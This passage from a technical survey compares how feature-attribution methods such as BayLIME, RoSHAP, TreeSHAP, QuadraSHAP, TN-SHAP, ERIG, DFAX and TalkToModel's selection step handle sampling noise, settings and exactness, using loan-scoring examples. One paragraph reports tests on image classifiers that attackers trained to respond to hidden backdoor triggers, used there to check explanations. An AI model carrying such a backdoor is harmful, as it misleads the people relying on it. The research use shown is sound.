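BayesLIME can also save queries through focused sampling, which favours the copies whose outputs the current explanation predicts least confidently. For images of French bulldogs, the explanation's estimated error settled after a couple of hundred queries, compared with more than 1,000 for random copies. Focused sampling adds three settings to $S$, $W$ and the confidence level: the batch size, the number of candidates and how strongly to favour uncertain ones.

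The paper's main reported result, an average improvement of 53%, is for stability under small changes to the input, not agreement between repeated runs. Without focused sampling, BayesLIME's central estimate is the same as LIME's for the same copies, so it varies just as much from run to run. It becomes more repeatable only when the explainer draws the extra copies. A narrow interval shows only that the estimate is close to what LIME would return with unlimited samples. If the model curves sharply near the input, even that estimate can describe the model poorly. BayesLIME reports the error of the linear fit separately, and a system should pass on that error too.

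### Adding prior knowledge

BayLIME, despite the similar name, is a separate method. It combines new samples with an estimate from before the query, called a prior. For one standardised numerical feature, with equal weights on all copies, the formula in *BayLIME* is

$$\text{attribution}=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha wn}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\hat\beta$$

where $\mu_0$ is the prior estimate and $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from $n$ new copies. The prior counts as $\lambda$ samples, and each new copy counts as $\alpha w$ samples, depending on its precision and weight.

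If the prior counts as 200 samples and the system has time for 100 new ones that count fully, the prior gets two-thirds of the weight. The prior doesn't change between runs, so the noise falls to a third. But if the prior is −0.10 and the true value is −0.25, the estimates will cluster tightly around −0.15. *BayLIME* acknowledges that a bad prior can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

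In tests with 200 repeated explanations of house-price predictions, BayLIME with a useful prior gave more consistent rankings than LIME when samples were scarce. Without a useful prior, BayLIME and LIME were indistinguishable, so the gain came from the prior. With some settings, increasing the number of samples initially made the rankings less consistent, because noisy new data reduced the influence of the unchanging prior. A designer who tuned BayLIME only for repeatability might therefore conclude that it should ignore the new data entirely.

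The prior in those tests was the average of LIME's explanations for similar cases. This is a questionable choice for loan applicants, since it pulls each person's explanation towards those of other people. If a system updates the average after every query, its answers will also change, so it has to store the prior as well.

Priors from a different kind of evidence look more promising. *BayLIME* tested image classifiers that attackers had trained to respond to a hidden trigger, so the correct explanation was known. A detection tool supplied the trigger's rough location as the prior. For one type of attack, BayLIME's average overlap with the true trigger was 0.637, compared with 0.599 for LIME and 0.150 for the tool alone. The improvement over LIME is small, but it shows that a prior can make an explanation more faithful as well as more repeatable. The designer must supply $\mu_0$ and $\lambda$,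 and can set $\alpha$ or let the program estimate it.

### Averaging over many runs

Averaging several runs, as in the earlier example with 25, gives no more precision per query than one large run. Averaging 24 runs of 100 samples gives roughly the same error as one run of 2,400, but a system can do the 24 runs in parallel.

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, apply repetition to the whole process, including training:

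1. Draw a random sample of the data with replacement, and train a new model on it.
2. Compute SHAP values for the rows that the sample left out.
3. Add up the absolute values for each feature to get its total for that run.
4. Repeat many times, then score each feature $j$ with

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

Here $P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which the feature's total was zero, $m_j$ is the median of its non-zero totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of its totals. The score is higher for features that contribute a similar amount in every run. A feature with a median of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and no zeros scores 50. One with a median of 12, a standard deviation of 6 and zeros in a fifth of the runs scores about 19, even though its typical contribution is larger.

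Xiang and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 1,000 features, of which only ten were informative. With 1,000 runs, RoSHAP ranked eight of the ten in its top 12. A single SHAP run ranked five in its top 12 and assigned no importance to four others, including the strongest. With ten runs, RoSHAP also ranked eight in the top 12, using about a hundredth of the SHAP computation. But it ranked a different feature first than it did with 1,000 runs, so the order had not yet stabilized.

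RoSHAP is useful for finding out which features matter in a dataset, such as which genes deserve an expensive laboratory test. It doesn't answer Alice's question, because each run trains a new model and the score adds up contributions over many people. Answering her would require keeping the model fixed and rerunning only the explainer. For the tree-based model in this simulation, every rerun would give the same values, because the SHAP algorithm for trees can compute them without sampling. All the variation in the simulation came from the data and the training.

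## Computing explanations exactly instead of by sampling

Some explainers, including the SHAP algorithm for trees, make no random draws, so they have no sampling error and need no random seed. Whether Shapley values can be computed without sampling for other models depends on the models' structure.

### One integral instead of 2^d evaluations

Each of $d$ features can be present or absent, which gives $2^d$ coalitions, and the Shapley formula uses the model's output for all of them. At a millisecond per query, this takes about 65 seconds per applicant with 16 features and more than 12 days with 30. These times assume a single baseline, and using 100 background rows takes 100 times as long.

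Shortcuts exist because the outputs are usually related. If a model adds up one term per feature, changing the income shifts the score by the same amount regardless of which other features are present, so a single subtraction replaces the sum. For models whose features interact, it helps to rewrite the formula first.

Give each feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1. Every order of arrival is then equally likely, and a Shapley value is an average over orders. If feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other feature has already arrived with probability $t$. The chance that exactly the features in $S$ came earlier is $t^{|S|}(1-t)^{d-|S|-1}$, and averaging over all arrival times gives the weight in the Shapley formula:

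$$\int_0^1 t^{|S|}(1-t)^{d-|S|-1}\,dt=\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}$$

The Shapley value is therefore

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\bigl[v(S_t\cup\{i\})-v(S_t)\bigr]\,dt$$

where $S_t$ is a random coalition that contains each other feature with probability $t$. The game theorist Guillermo Owen published this form in 1972. As Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, point out, the quantity under the integral is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $d-1$, so a limited number of evaluations determines it completely.

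The shop from earlier shows how this works. Its takings are $f=x_1x_2$, today's values are $(2,3)$ and the baseline is $(1,0)$. At time $t$ the price has switched from £1 to £2 with probability $t$, so its expected value is $1+t$. The expected number sold is $3t$. Switching the price adds £1 times the number sold, and switching the number sold adds three times the price:

$$\phi_1=\int_0^1 3t\,dt=1.5,\qquad \phi_2=\int_0^1 3(1+t)\,dt=4.5$$

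Integrated gradients leads to the same two integrals, because its straight path also passes through the values $1+t$ and $3t$. The two methods agree for any model that is linear in each feature separately.

Each integrand is a straight line, so its average is its value at $t=\tfrac12$, which is 1.5 for the price and 4.5 for the number sold. A single evaluation there gives the exact answer, which the evenly spaced steps in the earlier calculation only approximated.

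### Tree ensembles

In a decision tree, an input passes through a series of tests to a leaf, which holds the output. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* introduced TreeSHAP, which uses this structure to avoid listing coalitions.

Suppose the lender's model is a tree that splits income at £40,000 and debt at £8,000, with the four scores from the loan table in its leaves. To explain the applicant's score against the comfortable customer's, take the leaves one at a time. Let $a$ be the number of features that must have the applicant's value for a mixed input to reach the leaf, and $b$ the number that must have the baseline's. The integral then says that each of the $a$ features gains the leaf's score times

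$$\int_0^1 t^{a-1}(1-t)^b\,dt=\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}$$

and each of the $b$ features loses the score times $a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$.

| Values that lead to the leaf | Score | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's income, applicant's debt | 0.40 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Customer's income, applicant's debt | 0.60 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Applicant's income, customer's debt | 0.50 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Customer's income, customer's debt | 0.80 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
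| Total | | −0.25 | −0.15 |

The totals match the Shapley values from the original calculation. This saves no computation with two features, but a leaf at the end of six tests involves at most six features, even if the model has hundreds. For an ensemble that sums 100 such trees, with 64 leaves each and 100 background rows, the calculation takes under four million small steps.

TreeSHAP has two versions. The interventional version uses background data, as in this example. The path-dependent version instead averages both branches wherever a split uses an absent feature, weighting each branch by the number of training rows that followed it. Its running time grows with $TLD^2$, for $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves and depth $D$. Because the two versions define absence differently, they can give different attributions.

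The interventional version still varies between runs if the system draws new background rows for each query, as Kernel SHAP did on Give Me Some Credit, so the system has to keep the rows fixed.

Follow-up questions about groups of features are easy to answer exactly. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* uses the interventional version on models in which each signal, such as a patient's blood pressure, has many features. It sums each signal's attributions instead of averaging them, because only the sums account for the whole difference between the prediction and the background average.

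### Products of many factors

The shop's takings are a simple product of one factor per feature. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) extends the one-evaluation trick to longer products and to weighted sums of products. Models with this structure include the Cox models that doctors use to predict survival and some kernel machines. Tree ensembles also have it, because each leaf is a product of passed and failed tests.

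For such models, the expected product at time $t$ is the product of the expected factors, so the program doesn't have to evaluate individual coalitions. It then integrates over $t$ by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for choosing evaluation points and weights. With $m$ points, the rule is exact for polynomials of degree up to $2m-1$, so $\lceil d/2\rceil$ points give exact Shapley values. The shop needs one point, and a model with 1,000 features needs 500. Because the program reuses most of each product from one feature to the next, the work for each product grows with $d^2$ instead of $2^d$.

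Even $d^2$ scaling is slow with hundreds of thousands of features, so QuadraSHAP also accepts an error tolerance. It first calculates how many points are enough to keep every attribution within that tolerance. Mohammadi and colleagues timed both options on a graphics processor, using 30 background patients to explain Cox models.

| Data | Features | Exact | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 54,675 | 4.81 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
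| DNA methylation in brain tumours | 396,065 | 311 seconds | 0.36 seconds |

These times exclude constructing the quadrature points, which a system can do in advance. Explaining other models takes longer. For text classifiers with 5,000 word features, an explanation with the same tolerance took 0.4 to 4.9 seconds on a GPU and up to 24 seconds on a CPU, which is too slow for a conversation.

The tolerance is a computational setting, like a sample size, but it is much easier to choose because a designer can set it well below the last digit that users see. It controls only the integration error, not the error from using 30 patients to represent everyone. An attribution that is accurate to six decimal places for those 30 patients can still change noticeably if another 30 are used.

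Exact calculation can also restrict which output a system explains. For logistic regression, QuadraSHAP explains the odds, meaning the probability of one outcome divided by the probability of the other. Exact Shapley values for the probability itself are intractable in general. Converting the four loan scores to odds lowers income's share of the gap between the applicant and the comfortable customer from 62.5% to 57.5%. The loan officer would also have to interpret the explanation in odds rather than probabilities.

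### Tensor networks

One way to handle more complicated models is to compress the table of coalition outputs. For the shop, the outputs are 0 with neither feature present, 0 with only the price, 3 with only the number sold and 6 with both. Multiplying each entry of (1, 2) by each entry of (0, 3) gives all four outputs. With 20 features, a table of this kind has over a million entries, but 20 lists with 40 numbers in total can reproduce it.

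Most tables cannot be written as a single product. The loan scores can't, because 0.40 × 0.80 (0.32) would have to equal 0.60 × 0.50 (0.30). A tensor network therefore links many small tables, and its bond dimension controls how much information passes between neighbouring tables. A bond dimension of 1 allows only a single product, and the loan scores need 2.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) gives an exact SHAP algorithm for models that are tensor networks. For tensor trains, which are chains of small tables, the paper proves that the running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the model's size, given enough parallel processors. Decision trees, tree ensembles and linear models can all take this form. For general neural networks, however, exact SHAP is NP-hard, so no known algorithm computes it in polynomial time in the worst case. For networks that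 use only the values +1 and −1, the paper shows that exact SHAP becomes feasible if the layers are narrow, but can stay hard even if there are few layers.

Since most neural networks fall outside these cases, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, replace the network with something easier to explain. Their method, TN-SHAP, has three steps:

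1. Pick a region around the input and query the model on points and feature combinations there, about 250 times in their tests.
2. Train a tensor network to imitate the model's outputs.
3. Compute exact Shapley values for the tensor network.

The result is exact only for the imitation. If the imitation's output is within $\varepsilon$ of the model's for every coalition, each Shapley value is within $2\varepsilon$ of the model's own. An imitation accurate to 0.01 could reverse the order of two features whose attributions are almost 0.04 apart. In practice nobody knows $\varepsilon$, because finding it would require checking every coalition, which the method is meant to avoid.

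On a diabetes dataset, TN-SHAP took 2.8 milliseconds per explanation, or 68.2 milliseconds including a share of the training time. A sampling method with 100 model queries took 87.5 milliseconds. Both were very close to the exact values, with cosine similarities of 0.994 and 0.990 respectively. But cosine similarity is a poor measure of whether features are in the right order. It would be 0.99997 between the two explanations in the earlier example, where the third and fourth features swapped places. The dataset was also small enough for Heidari and colleagues to compute the exact values by brute force, so a designer working with it wouldn't need TN-SHAP.

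Each model trained to imitate the original served about 100 similar cases. If the 65.4 milliseconds of training per explanation is the total training time divided equally among those cases, the first person to request an explanation would wait around six seconds for the training to finish.

TN-SHAP has several settings of its own. Heidari and colleagues used a bond dimension of 16, a random feature order, a small neural network as the feature map that transforms each feature before it enters the tensor network, and a fitting region of 100 neighbouring cases with some added noise. The fitting region is a scale setting much like LIME's kernel width, and they recommend shrinking it when the model changes sharply nearby. Two separately trained imitations can give different explanations, so a dialogue system has to save the one it used.

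Heidari and Rabusseau adapt the idea to graphs such as molecules, linking the small tables in the same pattern as the atoms. They report cosine similarities above 0.99 with as few as 50 model queries. Their method trains on randomly sampled coalitions, so sampling error can still enter during training even though the final calculation is deterministic.

### Gradients

The plain gradient has no settings and takes one backward pass through a neural network to compute. One drawback is saturation, which is why the explanation for the earlier applicant earning £80,000 attributed none of the result to income.

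Noise is a second problem. For example, the output of a model that computes $x+0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ is always within 0.001 of $x$, so its graph is almost a straight line with slope 1. But its gradient is $1+10\cos(10{,}000x)$, which swings between −9 and 11. Repeating a query gives the same gradient, but changing the fourth decimal place of the input can reverse the gradient's sign. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* attributes similar irregularities in neural networks to ordinary training, which rewards good predictions without smoothing the gradients.

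The gradient also depends on units. If the lender records income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds, income's gradient becomes 1,000 times larger and may exceed every other feature's gradient.

Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value fixes this, because a change of units then cancels out. However, the product, called gradient times input, has a built-in baseline of zero, so a feature whose value is zero never gets credit. For the shop, the gradients are 3 for the price and 2 for the number sold, so each feature gets £6. The total is £12, although the shop took only £6. Saturation also remains a problem, because a gradient of zero is still zero after multiplication.

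Entropy-regularized integrated gradients, or ERIG, accepts more settings in return for less noise. It follows the usual path from a baseline to the input and splits the change in output at each step among the features, using the weights

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$. The number $\tau$, called the temperature, controls how evenly ERIG shares the change. A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, so a noisy gradient has little effect.

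In tests on image classifiers, ERIG's explanations were about 47 times more stable under small changes to the image than those of the next-best method, but its average lead on measures of fidelity to the model was only 0.44%. These tests used a black baseline, 200 steps and a temperature of 3. The best temperature depends on how fast the network's output and gradients can change, which is generally intractable to calculate for deep networks, so the experimenters chose it by trying values from 0.001 to 1,000.

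The formula gives credit to features that the model ignores, which is a problem for loan applications. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, and $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1 along the path. The gradients are 1 and 0, so at a temperature of 3 the weights are about 0.58 and 0.42, and $x_2$ gets 42% of the credit. In a heat map of an image, an even layer of credit over all the pixels does little harm because the viewer looks for the bright spots, but a loan officer reading these two numbers would be badly misled.

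### Comparing groups without querying the model

*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* proposes a method called DFAX that needs only a dataset and the model's predictions for it. It looks at one feature $s$ at a time and measures how common the input's value $x_s$ is among rows that got the same prediction $y$, compared with all other rows:

$$I_s=p_s(x_s\mid y)-p_s(x_s\mid\text{not }y)$$

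If incomes near £30,000 are common among refused applicants and rare among approved ones, income gets a positive score as a reason for refusal. DFAX doesn't use artificial mixtures of two people's data. It was the fastest method on all three datasets in the paper's timing comparison, and it had the best average deletion and insertion scores over ten datasets.

DFAX needs a bandwidth to decide which incomes count as "near" £30,000. The bandwidth plays the same role in estimating density as kernel width does in LIME. The paper searched nine values for each dataset and kept the one with the best deletion and insertion scores on 100 validation cases. The chosen bandwidths ranged from about 0.007 to about 22 standard deviations of a feature. A faster version replaces the bandwidth with two other settings, the size and number of its subsamples.

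No choice of bandwidth helps when features affect the class only in combination. An example is XOR with two binary features, where the class is 1 if exactly one feature is 1, and all four possible inputs are equally common.

| First feature | Second feature | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first feature is 0 half the time and 1 half the time in both classes, so its two class densities are identical and their difference is zero. The second feature also gets zero for the same reason, even though the two features together determine the class completely. With the four rows as background data, Shapley values give each feature 0.25 for the input (1, 0), which add up to the gap between the output of 1 for that input and the average of 0.5.

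DFAX can also make the opposite mistake, giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use. If a model uses only income, but people in some postcodes earn less, DFAX will give credit to the postcode. Two models that make the same predictions on the dataset always get the same explanations, even if they work in different ways. DFAX describes what sets refused applicants apart, which may be worth knowing, but this doesn't answer a user who asks why the model refused her.

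### Models that are their own explanation

A designer who can choose the model can avoid a separate explainer altogether. An additive model has the form

$$f(x)=c+g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots+g_d(x_d)$$

where each $g_j$ can be any curve. The terms are the contributions, and SHAP with background data returns the same terms with their background averages subtracted. The background still matters for a single applicant's attributions, but it cancels when a user compares two applicants, because income's part of the difference is just $g(\text{first income})-g(\text{second income})$. That comparison needs no settings.

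Additive models, however, leave out interactions. In the loan table, the comfortable customer's lower debt raises the score by 0.10 at the applicant's income but by 0.20 at £45,000. The closest additive model changes the four scores from 0.40, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.80 to 0.375, 0.625, 0.525 and 0.775. All four decisions stay the same, and the higher income now adds 0.25 at either level of debt. The applicant's Shapley value of −0.25 for income overstated the effect of a raise in the original model, but it is exactly right in the additive one. A real lender would have to check how much accuracy is lost by using the simpler model.

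Something similar is possible for language models, at least in part. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) presents Steerling-8B, which has a layer of concepts just before the output. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from this layer. The concept module has 4% of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

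The exact sum covers only the last step. A large transformer, the usual type of network in language models, still computes how active each concept is, and part of the output passes through components that have no human-readable label. Users also have to trust that the label on a concept matches what it encodes.

The table lists what a designer still has to choose for each method, apart from the output to explain.

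| Method | Remaining settings |
|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | Version; background data for the interventional version |
| QuadraSHAP | Background data, error tolerance |
| Exact SHAP for tensor networks | Distribution that supplies absent features |
| TN-SHAP | Values for absent features, bond dimension, feature map, fitting region, feature order, training seed |
| TN-SHAP-G | Baseline, number of queries, bond dimension, training seed |
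| Gradient | None, but units affect the ranking |
| Gradient times input | None, but the baseline is always zero |
| ERIG | Baseline, path, number of steps, temperature |
| DFAX | Dataset, type of density estimate, bandwidth or subsample settings |
| Additive model | Background data, except when comparing two inputs |

### Exact attributions can still mislead

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) questions whether exact attributions give users the information they want. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. It is linear if the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each. The theorem shows that, for moderately rich classes of models, including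 neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves near an input.

The problem appears even with one feature. Suppose a model scores people on income alone, giving 0.40 at £30,000 and 0.60 at the baseline of £45,000. Any complete method must give income an attribution of −0.20. The score might rise steadily between the two incomes, or it might dip to 0.35 at £32,000 before rising. An applicant earning £30,000 who asks whether earning £2,000 more would help should be told yes in the first case and no in the second, but the attribution is the same in both. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because adding a dip whose attributions are zero leaves the total attributions unchanged.

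Comparing two exact methods may not reveal this. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so their agreement is weak evidence that a user can rely on either. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to a single fixed model, whereas the impossibility result of Caraker and colleagues concerns rankings that must hold across retrained models.

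Their theorem shows only that these methods can fail. For a linear model, dividing an attribution by the change in the feature gives the exact slope. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out when explanations are informative, meaning that they rule out some behaviour at other inputs that the prediction alone left open. Exact SHAP values are informative for decision trees only if the depth is limited. Gradients are uninformative for smooth functions in general, but informative if neither the function nor its gradient can change too fast.

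This is of limited help. An ensemble of 100 trees with six levels each is equivalent to a single tree with up to 600 levels. Because its depth is limited, SHAP gives the user some information, but the theorem doesn't establish how much. Even an additive model fails the test if its curves can be arbitrarily jagged, because a user who knows that income contributes −0.20 at £30,000 can't infer its contribution at £32,000. For additive models, this is easy to fix by showing the user the whole curve.

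Another response is to abandon the axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) describes an attribution method designed to be neither complete nor linear, partly in answer to Bilodeau and colleagues. But avoiding the theorem's assumptions doesn't prove that a method works, and this one has to learn from data and needs a setting for how much surrounding context to use. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients either, since they aren't complete. They correctly give the effect of a vanishingly small change, but applicants usually care about larger changes.

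Exact attributions can mislead people about the world even when they describe the model correctly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that Shapley values, integrated gradients, LIME and other methods assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the outcome but help the model cancel noise in another feature. Suppose a lender's income records include one-off bonuses, and its model subtracts them because they don't predict repayment. For an applicant with a £2,000 bonus, the bonus raises the attribution for recorded income by £2,000 and receives an attribution of −£2,000 itself. She may conclude that the bonus hurt her chances, when it had no net effect on the model's output.

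Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the user's question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. This suits a conversation well. If an applicant asks whether an extra £2,000 would help, the system can run the model at £32,000 and report the new score. The answer is exact and repeatable, takes little compute, and requires no setting except the amount the applicant named. If she asks whether any raise up to £5,000 would lower her score, the system can test every £100 step, which takes 50 runs and would miss only very narrow dips.

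Direct queries are less useful to someone who doesn't know what to ask. With 30 features, there are too many possible changes to try, but an attribution can suggest where to start. The system can then test each suggestion on the model before presenting it.

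## Choosing settings without asking the user

Exact calculation removes the need for a random seed and a sample size, but most exact methods still need a baseline or background data, and LIME still needs a kernel width. If the system chooses these values instead of the user, the method is "hyperparameter-free" in the weaker sense. A program that chooses settings needs a score to compare them, so its choice depends on what the score measures.

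### How TalkToModel picks an explanation

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a dialogue system that answers questions about models trained on tables. Slack and Lakkaraju had also worked on the interviews in which 17 of 26 practitioners wanted the system to decide which explanation method to run. TalkToModel makes this decision for each input, unless the user requests a particular method:

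1. Run five explainers: LIME with kernel widths of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.0, and Kernel SHAP. Their other settings stay at the software's defaults.
2. Rank the features in each explanation by the absolute size of their attributions.
3. Add random noise to the top-ranked feature and measure the average change in the model's output. Do the same for the top two features together, then the top three, and so on up to half the features.
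4. Add up these average changes, and pick the explanation with the highest total.
5. If the best totals are less than 0.01 apart, pick the more stable explanation, meaning the one whose top features change least when the input changes slightly.

Slack and colleagues call the average change in step 3 the fudge score:

$$\text{Fudge}(f,x,m)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x)-f(x+\epsilon_n\odot m)\bigr|$$

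Here $m$ is a string of ones and zeros that marks which features to disturb, $\epsilon_n$ is the noise in the $n$th copy, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. The total for an explanation $\phi$ is

$$\text{Faith}(\phi)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{Fudge}(f,x,m_k)$$

where $m_k$ marks the explanation's top $k$ features. If an explanation has found the features that matter, disturbing them should move the output more than disturbing others would.

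The procedure replaces one unfamiliar setting, the kernel width, with several others:

| Setting | Value in TalkToModel |
|---|---|
| Explainers to compare | The five above |
| Size of the noise | 0.05 |
| Noisy copies for each fudge score | 10,000 |
| Largest group of top features | Half the features, rounded down |
| Chance of redrawing a categorical value, such as a job type | 30% |
| Tie margin | 0.01 |

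These values affect which explanation the system picks. Suppose a model has four features, and near the input, a one-unit increase in each raises the output by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 respectively. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, an explanation with the correct order scores about 0.020 + 0.023 = 0.043, and one that swaps the top two features scores about 0.012 + 0.023 = 0.035. The gap is less than 0.01, so the system treats the two as tied and picks the more stable one, even if that one ranks the wrong feature first.

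A rerun could pick a different winner because LIME draws new copies of the input and may return a different ranking, which gets a different score. The tie-break could also pick a different explanation if two are about equally stable, and ties are probably common because neighbouring kernel widths often give similar rankings. Noise in the fudge scores is rarely the reason, because with 10,000 copies the total in this example has a standard error of about 0.0002, which matters only when two totals are almost exactly 0.01 apart.

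The attribution values can change meaning when a different explanation method is selected. A LIME coefficient describes a slope near the input, whereas a Shapley value is a feature's share of the prediction's difference from the background. A system that selects a method separately for each input may also explain one applicant with LIME and the next with SHAP, which makes their attributions hard to compare. Saving the selected explanation keeps it the same when a query is repeated, but doesn't make attributions for different applicants easier to compare.

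The score also can't distinguish between the −0.20 and −0.25 that different kernel widths gave for income in the loan example, because it depends only on the order of the features. The noise is small, so the score favours features that matter close to the input. For the applicant on £80,000, the model's output stopped rising at £40,000, so disturbing the income slightly changes nothing. SHAP may rightly credit income with raising the output, but that would lower its score here. The noise is also the same size for every numerical feature, so the features need a common scale. Otherwise, an income recorded in pounds would change by only a few pence.

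With eight features, the five explanations need up to 5 × 4 × 10,000 = 200,000 model queries before any tie-break. Small models can process these in large batches, and Slack and colleagues report that responses typically take under two seconds. At 0.2 seconds per query, as in the earlier image example, the same queries would take about 11 hours.

The TalkToModel user study compared the whole system with a dashboard, so it doesn't show whether the selection step improved the explanations. The study's model was a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, for which TreeSHAP could have computed exact Shapley values with no need to choose among estimators.

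### Trading fit for repeatability

*OptiLIME* automates only the kernel width. As described earlier, a wider kernel tends to make LIME more repeatable but its linear model less accurate. OptiLIME therefore takes a target for the fit, $\tilde R^2$, and looks for the widest kernel that still meets it. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the linear model reproduces, with nearby copies counting more. The search maximises

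$$l=\begin{cases}R^2 & \text{if } R^2\le\tilde R^2\\ 2\tilde R^2-R^2 & \text{if } R^2>\tilde R^2\end{cases}$$

With a target fit of 0.9, a kernel that fits at 0.85 scores 0.85, and one that fits at 0.97 scores 0.83. The better fit scores lower because exceeding the target suggests that the kernel could be wider and the explanation more repeatable.

The formula does not measure repeatability directly. It relies on the fit falling steadily as the kernel widens, which was true for the toy dataset but not for the earlier wine data. If the fit rises and then falls, two widths can meet the target, and the formula gives both the same score.

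*OptiLIME* tests the method on a model that uses 79 features to predict the risk of death, trained on a survey of 14,407 people. With a target of 0.9, explaining the prediction for one person took 123 seconds on a laptop, and for another it took 147. The second person's explanation needed a narrower kernel and was less repeatable on the VSI and CSI indices. An extra year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 for the first person, aged 65, and by 0.79 for the second, aged 49. Some of that difference may come from the kernels, since the two explanations cover regions of different sizes.

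The designer still has to choose a target fit, but this is easier to understand than a kernel width and means roughly the same thing on different datasets. The search is random, so the system should save the width it finds. *AutoLIME and PWA LIME towards robust explanations of deep dynamical models* also tunes the kernel width automatically, with a two-level optimisation that balances fidelity and robustness.

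The designer can remove some settings instead of tuning them. By default, LIME uses ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero to protect against noisy data. *OptiLIME* points out that the black box's outputs contain no noise, and shows that the shrinkage can badly distort the explanation when the kernel is narrow. Ordinary regression avoids this distortion, and nobody has to choose how strongly to shrink the coefficients.

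### Searching over explainers and their settings

Other tools search for settings before anyone asks a question. *PnPXAI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents software that detects the type of model, lists the explainers that work with it, and tries a grid of settings for each one. By default, the software keeps the settings with the best ABPC score, which measures how faithful an explanation is to the model.

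The researchers used the tuning software on 14 explainers for a network that detects liver tumours in CT scans, then checked the resulting maps against outlines of the liver drawn by medical experts. For most explainers, tuning moved more of the attribution inside the outline. The gains were largest for LIME and Kernel SHAP, which suggests that the choice of superpixels matters most for them.

Choosing settings with one score and checking them with another is a good design, because an explainer can do well on a single score by exploiting its quirks. For the check, Kim and colleagues counted the whole liver as correct, because the network might use the liver's shape as well as the tumour. But if the network had learned to rely on something outside the liver, a faithful map would have scored badly.

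PnPXAI also gives the user up to 14 tuned maps instead of a single answer. In a survey, 31 machine-learning developers and researchers rated their satisfaction with the automatic tuning at 3.94 out of 5 on average. They could have tuned an explainer themselves, so their ratings are weak evidence of how satisfied doctors or loan officers would be.

*o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that selects the highest-scoring of 11 explainers for models that match social-media posts to claims that fact-checkers have already reviewed. The tool scores each explanation on faithfulness to the model and on plausibility, meaning agreement with the words that human annotators marked as the reason for the match. The test data had 512 annotated pairs.

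| Explainer | Average of the two scores | Agreement with annotators | Faithfulness to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.963 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.797 | 0.627 | 0.967 |
| Saliency (the plain gradient) | 0.794 | 0.621 | 0.966 |
| LIME | 0.781 | 0.599 | 0.962 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.757 | 0.563 | 0.952 |

Occlusion ranked first because of its plausibility score. The five faithfulness scores are almost the same, so Gradient SHAP would overtake occlusion only if faithfulness had more than 92% of the weight. Rewarding plausibility is risky when an explainer is meant to reveal how a model works. If the model matches posts for a reason no annotator thought of, the most faithful explanation gets a lower plausibility score for showing that reason.

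The winning method also depended on how Kriš and colleagues ran the search. When they searched all 35 combinations, saliency won if they merged the two scores into one, and occlusion won if they treated the scores as separate goals. Among the faster algorithms that treated the scores separately, one selected occlusion and two selected saliency.

The exhaustive search took 1.1 hours, which is too long while a user is waiting but acceptable for a designer who runs it once during setup. The system then uses the same explainer for everyone, so explanations are comparable across applicants and the search adds no delay to the conversation.

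### A baseline on the decision boundary

The automatic choices so far affect how an explainer probes the model. Choosing a baseline automatically also determines what is being explained. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for integrated gradients on two-class models. The baseline should be the closest realistic input to which the model gives a probability of exactly one half, so that it favours neither class.

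Their program finds such inputs by stepping back and forth across the boundary:

1. Start from a known input and see which class the model prefers.
2. Pick a random example of the other class and move towards it. The further the model's output is from one half, the bigger the step.
3. Repeat until the output is close enough to one half.
4. Collect many such points, and use the one nearest to the input being explained.

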